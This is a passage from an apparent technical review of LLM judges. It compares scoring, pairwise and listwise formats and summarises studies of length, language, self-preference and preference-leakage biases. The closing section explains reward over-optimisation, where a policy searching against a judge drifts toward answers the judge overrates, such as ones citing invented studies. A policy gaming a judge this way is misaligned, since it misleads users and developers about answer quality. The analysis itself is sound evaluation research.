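| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% | 29.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 22.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.8% | 49.3% |

Coarse scores cause many of these conflicts. If answers A and B both get a 4 and the judge then picks A in a comparison, the pair counts as a conflict, even though the scores did not favor B. For the 70B Llama, using expected scores alone cut the conflict rate to 17.1%, and lengthening the scale alone cut it to 17.9%.

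Comparisons also contribute to the conflicts, because position bias can produce a tie where the scores have a clear winner. The judges ran with random sampling, which would cause some conflicts even between two runs of the same format.

The last judge in the table is a Llama model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Wang and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics damaged its ability to judge. Its comparisons violated transitivity in 44.6% of sets of four answers, compared with 20.3% for the ordinary 8B Llama. Its high conflict rate therefore probably reflects problems in both formats.

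A conflict between the formats does not show which one is right. Conflicts may matter less when a developer averages over many verdicts. *RankJudge* (2026) ranked a set of judges by their accuracy on 100 pairs of conversations, once with each format. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.81, although some judges changed position.

### Whether comparing is easier for a language model

Some of the evidence that people compare better than they rate comes from political science, where researchers measure qualities such as how negative a campaign advertisement is. Scores calculated from ordinary workers' comparisons have proved more reliable than experts' direct ratings. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models also compare better than they rate.

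The researchers used three collections of texts that people had already compared in pairs: survey answers expressing fear of immigration, campaign ads attacking opponents, and statements by members of Congress who were grandstanding. Five open-weight models rated each text from 1 to 9 and also compared texts in pairs. The researchers fitted Bradley–Terry scores to both the human and the model comparisons, so the human reference scores came from the same kind of data as the models' pairwise scores.

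Comparisons gave better measurements than written ratings, which clustered around a few numbers. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, gave most advertisements either a 1 or an 8. But expected ratings usually matched or beat comparisons at ordering the texts. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 72B, the largest model, with five worked examples in each prompt. The error is the typical distance from the reference score on a 0-to-1 scale.

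| Texts | Rank correlation, expected ratings | Rank correlation, comparisons | Error, expected ratings | Error, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of immigration | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Negative advertisements | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Grandstanding | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.19 |

Ratings ordered the texts more accurately in all three collections, but comparisons estimated the distances between texts more accurately in two of them. Best-of-N uses only the order, while GRPO also uses the distances. These texts were not answers to a prompt, so the result may not fully apply to judging a policy's answers.

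Licht and colleagues argue that people do better when comparing texts than when rating them because they make fewer calibration errors, which are errors in how they use the scale. A person may become stricter or more lenient while rating hundreds of texts. A language model that rates each text in a separate call has no earlier ratings to drift from, which may be why comparing helps it less.

A pointwise judge may rate more accurately when it has a reference answer to compare with. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) added a reference answer to pointwise prompts and checked whether the better of two answers got the higher score. Average accuracy rose from 67.8% to 73.6% for 11 open-weight models, and from 80.0% to 81.7% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. A reference may therefore give a weak pointwise judge some of the benefit of seeing a second answer, although a good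 reference also supplies correct information that a rival answer may lack.

### One judge, three formats

In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) had the same judges score, compare and rank the same items. The items were short descriptions of runs in LunarLander, a simulation in which a policy fires a small spacecraft's engines to land it on a pad. The runs were in groups that started from the same state and then developed independently. At each of 279 checkpoints, drawn from five stages of the policy's training, every run still in progress had a description of what happened from then on, including physical measurements and the outcome, such as a crash or a landing. This gave 2,046 descriptions.

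Two judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored each description from 0 to 10, compared descriptions in pairs, and ranked all the descriptions from the same checkpoint. The correct order came from the simulation's reward. The table shows how often the judges ordered a pair correctly, counting a tie as half right.

| Judge | Scoring each | Comparing two | Ranking all | Pairs with tied scores |
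|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 65.2% | 64.3% | 47% |
| Flash | 55.3% | 66.0% | 65.7% | 50% |

Pairwise comparison beat pointwise rating by 8 to 10 points, and listwise ranking did about as well as pairwise comparison. The pairwise figures cover 823 pairs, while those for the other two formats cover all 6,792.

Flash, the stronger judge, ranked descriptions more accurately than Flash-Lite but scored them less accurately. Yu attributes this to Flash's extreme scores. It gave 274 descriptions a 0 and 731 a 9, together about half of the total. When ranking, Flash had to put similar ones in order, and only 2.7% of pairs tied. Its rankings also changed less than Flash-Lite's when the descriptions appeared in a different order.

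But ties don't explain the whole gap. If tied pairs count as half right, Flash must have been right on about 61% of the pairs whose scores differed, and Flash-Lite on about 63%. Both figures are below the judges' ranking accuracy on all pairs, even though pairs with different scores should be easier. Yu used only written scores, so the experiment doesn't show how much expected scores would have helped.

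The accuracies are low partly because they are measured against the simulation's reward, which does not always match the judges' instructions. The instructions called for a lander that came to rest on the pad, but the simulation gives no landing bonus while the engines are still firing slightly. In 76% of the runs that ended at the time limit, the lander was already standing still on both legs. A judge that counted such a run as a success followed its instructions but could be marked wrong. Both judges almost always ranked the pair correctly when only one of the two landers had crashed.

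### How a second answer can distract a judge

The argument against comparison is that seeing two answers side by side makes every difference noticeable, including those that shouldn't count. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a job interviewer who is choosing between two engineers and may pick the more fluent speaker, although the other has better technical skills. The interviewer would pay more attention to what the job requires if they assessed each candidate separately.

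The researchers tested this on 319 adversarial answer pairs from the LLMBar test and 358 more ordinary pairs from the chat section of the original RewardBench. Each adversarial pair contains a plain answer that follows the instruction and an attractive one that doesn't. For both sets, the pointwise tests used expected scores on a 5-point scale.

| Judge | Adversarial pairs, rating | Adversarial pairs, comparing | Ordinary pairs, rating | Ordinary pairs, comparing |
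|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 75.7% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 91.9% | 96.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 88.6% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 90.2% | 93.9% |

Every judge did better with rating on the adversarial pairs and with comparison on the ordinary pairs. The result on ordinary pairs shows that expected scores don't always close the gap, although they did for Licht and colleagues. On the adversarial pairs, rating led by 16 points with GPT-3.5 but only 2 with GPT-4o, a difference of about six pairs that could be due to chance.

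One adversarial prompt calls for an example of artificial intelligence. The first answer lists many uses, from self-driving cars to fraud detection, while the second describes one robot vacuum cleaner. When GPT-3.5 compared the two, it chose the list because it was broader. When it assessed the list alone, its assessment included the point that the instruction called for a single example.

Judges often identified the flaw even when comparing answers. The researchers asked judges to describe each answer's strengths and weaknesses before the verdict, then read 100 explanations that ended in the wrong choice. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the answer it chose but gave the flaw too little weight.

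Jeong and colleagues therefore had judges analyse each answer in a separate call and then compare the two with both analyses in the prompt. This method, PREPAIR, raised accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 36.1% to 54.2% for GPT-3.5 and from 68.0% to 78.1% for GPT-4o mini, but by only 0.3 points for GPT-4o. Writing the same kind of analyses with both answers visible raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by less than 2 points, so most of GPT-3.5's gain came from reading the answers separately. On the ordinary questions in MT-Bench, PREPAIR lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 67.2% to 64.1% and left GPT-4o's unchanged.

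Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, changed the style of answers while trying to keep their quality fixed. They started with 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting instructions that a program could check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. GPT-4 then rewrote compliant answers to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering without breaking any instruction.

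Four open-weight judges, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen, had to consider only the formatting of an original answer and its rewritten version. Both answers met every requirement, so the correct verdict was a tie. The judges gave both answers the same rating in 85% to 93% of cases, but when comparing them directly, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7%, although the prompt allowed ties. In the comparisons, they picked a winner by style, the main remaining difference between the answers.

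A judge that gave every answer a 6 would also produce a tie every time, so a high tie rate doesn't prove that the ratings are good. The researchers therefore paired a compliant answer with one that broke one, two or three of the instructions. Both formats usually identified the compliant answer, especially when the other broke several instructions. When the worse answer also sounded assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, mostly when that answer broke only one or two instructions. Ratings stayed about as accurate as before.

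On MT-Bench, the researchers recorded which of two answers each judge preferred, rewrote the losing answer in one of the three styles, and ran the judge again. The rewrite changed which answer won about 35% of the time with pairwise comparison and 9% with pointwise rating. The gap was similar for all three styles and for large and small judges. Some of these changes may have been justified, because MT-Bench answers are open-ended and a program can't check that a rewrite left their quality unchanged. The formatting test is stronger evidence because a program checked every answer.

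These results contradict the second step of the argument for comparisons. Picking a winner may be easier than choosing a score, but a judge can pick one based on an irrelevant difference between the answers. A judge rating a single answer has nothing to compare it with, so it has to decide whether the answer meets the criteria.

GPT-4o's small gap on the adversarial pairs suggests that stronger judges are less easily distracted, but neither study tested models from 2026, and Tripathi's team left out GPT models.

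### From accurate verdicts to better rewards

The last step of the argument is that more accurate verdicts make better rewards. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested it for selecting answers. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 chat prompts from 0 to 100, and a program picked the highest-scoring one. Landesberg measured how much of the possible improvement this achieved:

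recovery = (quality of the judge's choice − average quality) / (quality of the best answer − average quality)

If the blue-sky answers have true qualities of 8, 6, 5 and 1, the average is 5. A judge that picks A has a recovery of 100%, and one that picks B has 33%. Landesberg calculated recovery over the whole set of prompts, using quality labels that came with the data.

GPT-5's scores had a recovery of only 21%. The judge used only about 20 of the scale's 101 points, and 67% of pairs tied. Its scores correlated with the quality labels at 0.47 across all prompts, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. The higher figure partly reflects agreement about which prompts tend to get good answers, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to one prompt.

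Landesberg then compared choosing by score with asking GPT-5 directly which answer was better, using 7,000 pairs of answers. Asking directly reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. Among the pairs that had tied on score but differed in labelled quality, GPT-5's direct comparisons were 78.5% accurate, so it could tell many of these answers apart even though it had given them the same score.

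The advantage did not hold in every test with four answers. With the comparisons already collected, recovery rose from 20.7% to 51.3%, but almost no prompt had verdicts on all six pairs. In a stricter test that compared every pair and accounted for the tokens used, pairwise comparison did worse than rating for GPT-4.1 mini and, in a small pilot, for GPT-5. Landesberg concludes that a gain on pairs doesn't guarantee a gain in best-of-N with more answers.

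The choice of judge can matter as much as the format. On 500 of the prompts, five judges used scores to choose among four answers, and their recovery ranged from 18.6% for Llama 3.3 70B to 69.4% for GPT-5.2.

For training, it also matters which verdicts are wrong. Yu trained LunarLander policies on comparisons generated from the simulation's reward, and in some runs reversed about a quarter of them. The average return was 262 with no reversals, 70 when the reversals were spread evenly over all pairs, 258 when they fell mostly on pairs of nearly equal quality, and 250 when they came from position bias. A version of the method with an additional learned model withstood all three kinds of error.

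Two judges with the same accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how well they work as sources of reward. Reversing a verdict on two nearly equal runs does little harm, and position bias averages out if the order is unrelated to the policy's actions. A preference for assertive answers would not average out, because the policy can get more reward by becoming more assertive. For training, the 35% of comparisons that changed with style may be a more serious problem than a similar rate of changes after swapping the order.

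Yu also trained policies with Flash-Lite's rankings as the only reward. The judge's instructions added a requirement to finish on the left half of the pad, which isn't part of the simulation's reward. In all five training runs, at least 97% of the episodes that didn't crash ended on the left, compared with 52% for policies trained on the simulation's reward. But the policies trained on the judge's rankings landed in only 27% of episodes, while policies trained on perfect comparisons at the same intervals landed in 92%. Early in training, nearly every episode crashed, and the judge could hardly tell which of two similar crashes was better. Yu did not train a policy on the judge's ratings, so this experiment doesn't show whether rankings would train a better one.

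### Choosing a format

Pairwise ranking works better than pointwise rating when answers differ mainly in overall quality and the judge returns only written scores, because many of those scores will tie. The advantage is smaller if the developer can read the probabilities the judge assigns to each possible score. Pairwise ranking is most useful for small sets of answers, because the number of pairs grows quickly as answers are added.

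Rating is safer when the criteria are specific, such as a list of formatting instructions. It is also safer when answers may be written to impress the judge, as on leaderboards or during training, when a policy can learn whatever style the judge prefers. Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots on MT-Bench more assertive, and the chatbots climbed much further in a ranking based on comparisons than in one based on ratings. Rating is also the only one of the three formats that can reject every answer for falling below a minimum standard.

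Listwise ranking was about as accurate as direct comparison in Yu's experiment and needed only one call for each ordering of a group. But how a judge orders two answers can depend on the other answers in the list. Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama 3 models rank answers A, B and C, then replaced C with a new answer, D. The order of A and B reversed in 7% to 11% of cases when the replaced answer came last in the prompt, and in 14% to 17% when it came first. In pointwise rating, replacing C could not have changed the scores of A and B.

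PREPAIR is a compromise for weaker judges that have to compare attractive but flawed answers. It needs an extra call to analyze each answer, but the judge can reuse that analysis in every comparison that includes the answer. With eight answers, this adds eight calls to the 28 comparisons.

A developer can also test the formats on a sample of the policy's own answers whose quality is known, counting ties as half right. The sample shouldn't include obviously bad answers, which make any judge look better. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers to the test, the correlation between GPT-5's scores and the quality labels rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at choosing among the original four.

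## Errors common to all three formats

Two kinds of error occur in all three formats. A judge may favor some feature other than quality, such as length, or it may be unable to tell whether an answer is correct. The format can still affect the size of the error. In tests by Tripathi and colleagues, a change of style swayed ratings less often than comparisons, but it did sway some ratings.

### Length

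A judge has length bias if it favours a longer answer when the extra text adds nothing useful. To measure this bias, an experiment has to change the length and keep the content fixed. Counting how often longer answers win doesn't measure it, because longer answers often contain more information.

Zheng and colleagues tested in 2023 whether judges prefer longer answers that add no information, using a "repetitive list" test. They took 23 chatbot answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and put the new list in front of the old one. A judge failed if it preferred the padded version. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), while GPT-4 failed on two (8.7%). The judges always called a tie when both answers were identical, so the padding caused the failures. GPT-4 had written the added text, so a preference for its own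 writing would have raised its failure rate.

The test was small, used judges that are now obsolete, and covered only crude padding. An answer with true but unnecessary details is harder to classify, because some users would want them.

The usual remedy is to correct for length after the judge has given its verdicts. A statistical model estimates how strongly the verdicts depend on length:

log-odds that A beats B = quality gap + c × length difference

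Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 0.5 in log-odds, but B is 100 words longer and the judge's length bias adds 0.8 per 100 extra words. The log-odds of the judge preferring A are then 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so A wins only 43% of the time. Setting the length difference to zero raises this to 62%. AlpacaEval 2 makes a similar correction to compute its length-controlled win rates.

The correction assumes that length itself has no value. If longer answers tend to be better because they are more complete, c partly reflects real quality, and the correction penalises thorough answers. The correction also uses the same c for every prompt, although extra sentences violate a request for a two-sentence explanation but may improve an essay. This matters less for a leaderboard, which averages over hundreds of prompts, than for rewards, which apply to individual answers.

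### Language and fluency

Judges may also favour text that resembles what they would write themselves. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes them as effectively equating quality with the probability of each token. A judge could then prefer a fluent but false answer to a clumsy but correct one. One way to test this is to translate the answers, which changes the wording but keeps the content.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, used multiple-choice questions that professionals had translated from English into 14 languages. The judge saw a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and the other in a second language. The researchers then calculated:

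preference for English = accuracy when the English answer is correct − accuracy when the English answer is wrong

A judge's preference for English is its accuracy when the English answer is correct minus its accuracy when the English answer is wrong. A judge with accuracies of 80% and 60% therefore has a preference of 20 points. Without a preference, the two accuracies would be equal, however well the judge knew the subject. A judge that always chose the English answer would have a preference of 100 points.

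Most of the seven judges favoured English answers when the question was in English. When the question was in another language, Aya Expanse 32B still almost always favoured English answers, while M-Prometheus 14B, a model trained to judge in many languages, almost always favoured answers in the language of the question. If a policy sometimes answers in English by mistake, best-of-N with a judge like Aya could return an English answer to a French question.

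Familiarity explains only part of this. For M-Prometheus, the correlation between its preference and the difference in the answers' perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4, so that difference accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation in its preference. At the same difference in perplexity, it was also more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

Zhou and colleagues also tested pairs in which both answers were in the same language, so the judge could not choose by language. Judges were most accurate for European languages and least accurate for Swahili and Yoruba, where some did little better than guessing. Translating both answers into English before judging might help, though translation can introduce errors.

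### The judge's own writing

A judge has self-preference if it favours its own answers more than their quality justifies. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues compared judges' verdicts with people's. GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher one. But the judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The study had too little data to determine whether the judges had self-preference. A controlled test like the one for length was difficult because the researchers could not easily rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

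Questions with checkable answers avoid part of this problem. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that stronger models chose their own answers more often, largely because those answers were correct. Judges also chose their own wrong answers over correct ones, mainly on questions they were bad at answering.

This pattern could arise even if judges don't favor their own answers, because a judge that can't solve a question may choose a wrong answer whoever wrote it, and its own answers to such questions are often wrong. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) therefore repeated each comparison, replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. The table shows the average probability that a judge gave to the inferior answer. The middle column is calculated from the other two.

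| Judge and test | Own inferior answer | Another model's inferior answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, reading comprehension | 33.5% | 41.1% | −7.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout, reading comprehension | 35.3% | 28.8% | +6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, open-ended instructions | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, open-ended instructions | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |

Llama 3.1 8B looked biased toward its own answers in the original comparison, but it was even more likely to choose other models' wrong answers. Gemma had a large preference for its own answers even with the control. Across the experiments that Roytburg and colleagues repeated, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and 44% of the experiments showed no bias or a bias against the judge's own answers. For the open-ended instructions, a majority of three other language models decided which answer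 was inferior, so those results depend on their judgments.

Among the Qwen2.5 judges, the remaining bias on open-ended instructions rose with size, from −2.3 points for the 3B model to 4.9 for the 7B, 9.2 for the 14B and 11.9 for the 32B, so a more capable judge is not necessarily less biased.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers of 20 other models to 100 questions, and the researchers kept pairs whose average scores differed by at most 0.25 points out of 10. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with others of supposedly equal quality, in both orders. They defined self-preference as:

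share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer in both orders − the same share for an arbitrary answer in pairs written by other models

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them, and three had a self-preference close to zero. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a self-preference of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own answer in 19.3% of pairs against a baseline of 42.2%, a self-preference of −0.229.

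Subtracting the baseline can't remove general preferences for style, though Yang and colleagues say it does. Either answer in a pair can be the arbitrary one, so the baseline is on average half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, and subtracting it mostly corrects for indecision. A judge that likes bullet points and also writes them would still get a positive score. Llama 3.2 3B scored −0.001, but both of its shares were 0.7%. It almost never gave the same verdict in both orders, so its score isn't evidence of fairness.

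To reduce the bias, the researchers had judges choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, with the majority deciding the winner. In models with a strong bias, this reduced it by 31.5% on average.

Hiding the author's name does little to stop a model from favouring its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge of medical answers ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges ranked it. Revealing the authors lowered this bias by about 8%, while removing the scoring rubric did not weaken it.

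Self-preference also appears in ratings. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle both images and text and found self-preference in all of them, though GPT-4o's was fairly low. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found that judges favoured their own model family only slightly in a test with stories.

Self-preference matters most when a judge compares answers from different models, as on a leaderboard. In best-of-N and GRPO, all the answers usually come from one policy, so a fixed bonus for that policy doesn't change their relative scores. A preference for familiar style still does, because some of the policy's answers will resemble the judge's writing more than others.

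### A related model's writing

Developers often train a small model on answers written by a larger one. If the larger model then judges the smaller one's answers, it may favour them because they share its style. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this bias, called preference leakage, in *Preference Leakage*.

They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The copies, called students, had the same starting point and the same prompts, and differed only in who had written their training answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other. For each student, the researchers' formula simplifies to:

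leakage = (a − b) / (a + b)

Here a is the student's win rate according to its teacher, the model that wrote its training answers, and b is its win rate according to the other student's teacher. The final score is the average of the two students' scores. If each student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, the final score is 20%.

| Teachers and judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
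|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The formula detects only differences between two judges, so it would miss a style preference that GPT-4o and Llama share. Their scores near zero therefore do not show that they are neutral. Both of the other pairs include Gemini.

Half of these results come from AlpacaEval 2, where the corresponding scores for GPT-4o and Gemini were 18.4% and 18.6%. So a test designed to reduce the effect of length can still be heavily biased towards related models.

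Li and colleagues studied Mistral models trained on answers from GPT-4o and Gemini, and varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote those answers. The bias weakened as the relationship became more distant.

| Author of the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A model from the same family and series | 8.9% |
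| A model from the same family but a different series | 2.8% |

A developer who uses different models as teacher and judge could therefore still get almost as much bias if the teacher learned from the judge. Such links are hard to trace when companies don't publish their training data.

The score also depends on how the student learns. It fell to 5.2% when students learned from the large models' preference labels through DPO instead of copying their answers. DPO is closer than copying to how a policy learns from a judge's rewards, but it still passed on some of the judge's preferences.

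The judges didn't need to recognise their students to favour them. When asked to identify their own students' answers, they were right only 30% to 53% of the time, roughly what guessing would produce. The answers did contain traces of their teachers, since a small classifier trained on them could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time.

To find out which traces mattered, the researchers had another model rewrite the answers before they were judged. For the GPT-4o and Gemini students, neutralising the style reduced the score from 17.5% to 9.0%, neutralising the format reduced it to 9.8%, and changing the wording reduced it to 11.2%. The three reductions add up to more than the original score, so they overlap.

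Human labels can show whether a judge's preference is an error. Li and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with people's on answers by student models (models trained on GPT-4's output, such as Vicuna). GPT-4's rate of wrongly choosing the student model's answer was 17.8 percentage points higher than its rate of wrongly rejecting it. The gap was 18.3 points after changing the prompt and 18.7 after paraphrasing the answers, although rewriting had helped in the previous experiment. Step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 15.6. Calibration, which measures the bias on a separate set of examples and adjusts the verdicts, lowered it most, to 7.3.

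### Panels and shared biases

A developer can reduce the influence of any one judge by averaging the scores of several. The error of an average has three parts:

error of the average = shared bias + average individual bias + average random error

Averaging the scores of k judges reduces the standard deviation of the random error from s to s/√k if the judges' errors are independent. Averaging also shrinks a bias that only one judge has. If one judge in a panel of three gives its own answer three extra points, that answer's average rises by only one. But if every judge gives long answers three extra points, the average for those answers rises by three, regardless of the panel's size.

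Averaging scores from several judges can make a wrong result more certain if the judges share a bias. Suppose answer A deserves an 8 and the longer answer B a 6, but every judge adds three points to B for its length, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. With one judge, A gets the higher score 24% of the time. With nine judges, this falls to 2%, because averaging cancels most of the random error that occasionally let A win.

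A panel should therefore work best against self-preference if its members come from different model families and were not trained on one another's outputs. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* suggests reserving one model family for judging and never using it in the systems under test, but adds that the bias may persist because different models' training texts overlap.

Panels are less promising against length or language bias, since most judges in the tests shared these biases. The padded lists misled both Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5, and most of Zhou's judges favoured English answers to English questions. Before relying on a panel, a developer can test each member on padded or translated answers, because adding judges that make the same mistakes won't help.

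### Problems the judge cannot check

A judge that is neutral about style can still reward a wrong answer because it doesn't detect the mistake. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare two weak models' answers to ten mathematics questions. GPT-4 saw each pair of answers in both orders, which gave 20 judgments. They counted a judgment as a failure if GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct.

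| Method | Failures |
|---|---|
| Default prompt | 14 of 20 |
| Judge reasons through the problem first | 6 of 20 |
| Judge also sees a reference answer | 3 of 20 |

GPT-4 could solve some of these problems when asked separately, yet it accepted wrong answers to them. A language model predicts each token from all the text before it, and when it judges, that text includes the candidate answers. If an answer contains a plausible but wrong step, the judge may repeat the step in its own explanation and reach the same wrong result. Having the judge reason first didn't fully solve this, because the candidate answers were still in the prompt. GPT-4 was therefore made to solve each problem in a separate call, without the candidates, and then judge with its own solution as the reference. With only 20 judgments, the drop from six failures with reasoning first to three with the reference could be due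 to chance.

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built a harder test, *JudgeBench*. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept those it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. This produced 350 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Both answers in a pair came from the same model, so they were similar in style and a judge couldn't choose based on which model wrote them.

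Tan and colleagues show a judge each pair of answers in both orders and mark it wrong on that pair if its verdicts conflict. They compare the scores with a guessing rate of 50%, but a judge that flipped a coin separately for each order would score only 25%, and one that always chose the first answer would score zero. Low scores can therefore reflect position bias as well as an inability to identify the better answer.

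GPT-4o scored 50.9% when prompted only to make a choice, and 56.6% when prompted to write its own answer first and then analyse the candidates. With the second prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3%, DeepSeek-R1 73.1% and o3-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model from early 2025, 80.9% at its highest setting. ChatEval, in which several language models debate before the verdict, scored 34.0%. Models have since become much better at mathematics and coding, so current judges should do better on these questions, but a newer policy also attempts harder problems.

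The researchers compared each model's accuracy as a judge with its accuracy when solving the same problems.

| Model | Solving, all | Judging, all | Solving, maths | Judging, maths | Solving, coding | Judging, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% | 58.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% | 60.7% | 66.1% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% | 37.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

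Overall, GPT-4o and Claude judged answers about as accurately as they solved problems, but they judged more accurately than they solved in mathematics and less accurately in coding. Both differences are examples of the validation–generation gap. Claude solved 88.1% of the coding problems but chose the correct program in only 64.3% of the pairs. A judge that has solved a mathematics problem can look for the candidate with the same result, but two correct programs can look very different, so a judge that has written a working program must still trace how each candidate behaves. Where possible, running the program is a better check than asking a judge.

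Judges had particular trouble spotting their own mistakes. When the researchers built a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude scored 44.8% on them, while GPT-4o, the weaker judge on the original set, scored 53.9%. This is partly because the researchers kept only questions that Claude sometimes got wrong. A policy that judges itself during training has the same problem, since the answers that most need checking are to problems it can't solve reliably.

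### When a reference answer is not enough

A reference answer helps most when the judge only has to compare final results. Grading a partly correct solution is harder because the judge must decide which steps are valid and how much credit each one earns. *RealMath-Eval* tested this with 224 real student solutions to 14 high-school exam problems. Experts first graded every solution. Four judges then received the problem, a reference solution and a rubric with points for each step, and reasoned before giving a score.

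The researchers also had language models write 224 student-style solutions to the same problems, and the experts graded these in the same way. The table shows how often each judge's score was wrong by at least two points.

| Judge | Student solutions | Model-written solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.7% | 43.4% |

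No judge matched the experts' scores exactly on more than 38% of the student solutions. Unclear grading rules don't explain these errors, because when a second person graded 50 of the solutions, the two human scores matched exactly in 82% of cases and never differed by two points or more.

The researchers examined 64 of Gemini's large errors in grading student work. In 26 of them, the main problem was how many points to deduct for a mistake. Gemini often gave partial credit for work that followed a calculation error, though the rubric gave none. In 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic. The other 18 involved skipped steps or unusual presentation. A reference solution shows what a complete argument looks like, but the judge still has to identify what is missing from the student's.

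All four judges did better on model-written solutions, which suggests that the students' reasoning was less familiar to them. The right-hand column is more relevant to rewards because policies are language models. Even in that column, the best judge was wrong by two points or more on about one solution in eight. A judge that passes a test on model-written answers may still grade people's answers unreliably.

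Gemini's rate of large errors on student work rose from 28.7% to 34.8% when the prompt added a verification step, and to 31.2% when grades were decided by a vote across several runs. Voting can remove mistakes that vary between runs, but not a consistently lenient reading of the rubric. When researchers rewrote 72 badly graded solutions in a standard format without changing their logic, Gemini still misgraded 88.9% of them by at least two points, so untidy presentation was not the main cause of the errors.

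## What happens when a judge's verdicts are optimised against

A benchmark measures a judge on a fixed set of answers. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning instead search for the answers that the judge scores highest, including those it overrates. A judge that makes few errors can therefore still be a poor source of reward if the policy can produce the answers that the judge gets wrong. The judge's scores then keep rising while the quality of the answers stops improving or falls, which researchers call reward over-optimisation or reward hacking.

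### A judge that is right 95% of the time

Suppose half of a policy's answers to the blue-sky prompt are correct, 45% are wrong in ordinary ways, and 5% are wrong and cite an invented physics study. The judge scores the first two kinds properly, so it is right on 95% of the answers, but it gives the third kind its top score, above every correct answer.

Best-of-N returns a correct answer only if none of the N answers cites an invented study and at least one is correct:

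P(correct answer) = 0.95^N − 0.45^N

The first term is the chance that no answer is overrated, and the second is the chance that all N answers are wrong in ordinary ways.

| N | Correct answer | Overrated answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 70% | 10% |
| 4 | 77% | 19% |
| 8 | 66% | 34% |
| 16 | 44% | 56% |
| 64 | 4% | 96% |

The first few extra samples help because they make it more likely that at least one answer is correct. Beyond N = 4, additional samples mostly increase the chance of selecting an answer that the judge overrates. The average score of the selected answers keeps rising as N grows, so a developer who watched only the scores would keep increasing N.

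The direction of the errors matters more than their number. If the judge's errors were all correct answers scored too low, its accuracy would still be 95%, but best-of-16 would return a correct answer in more than 99.9% of cases.

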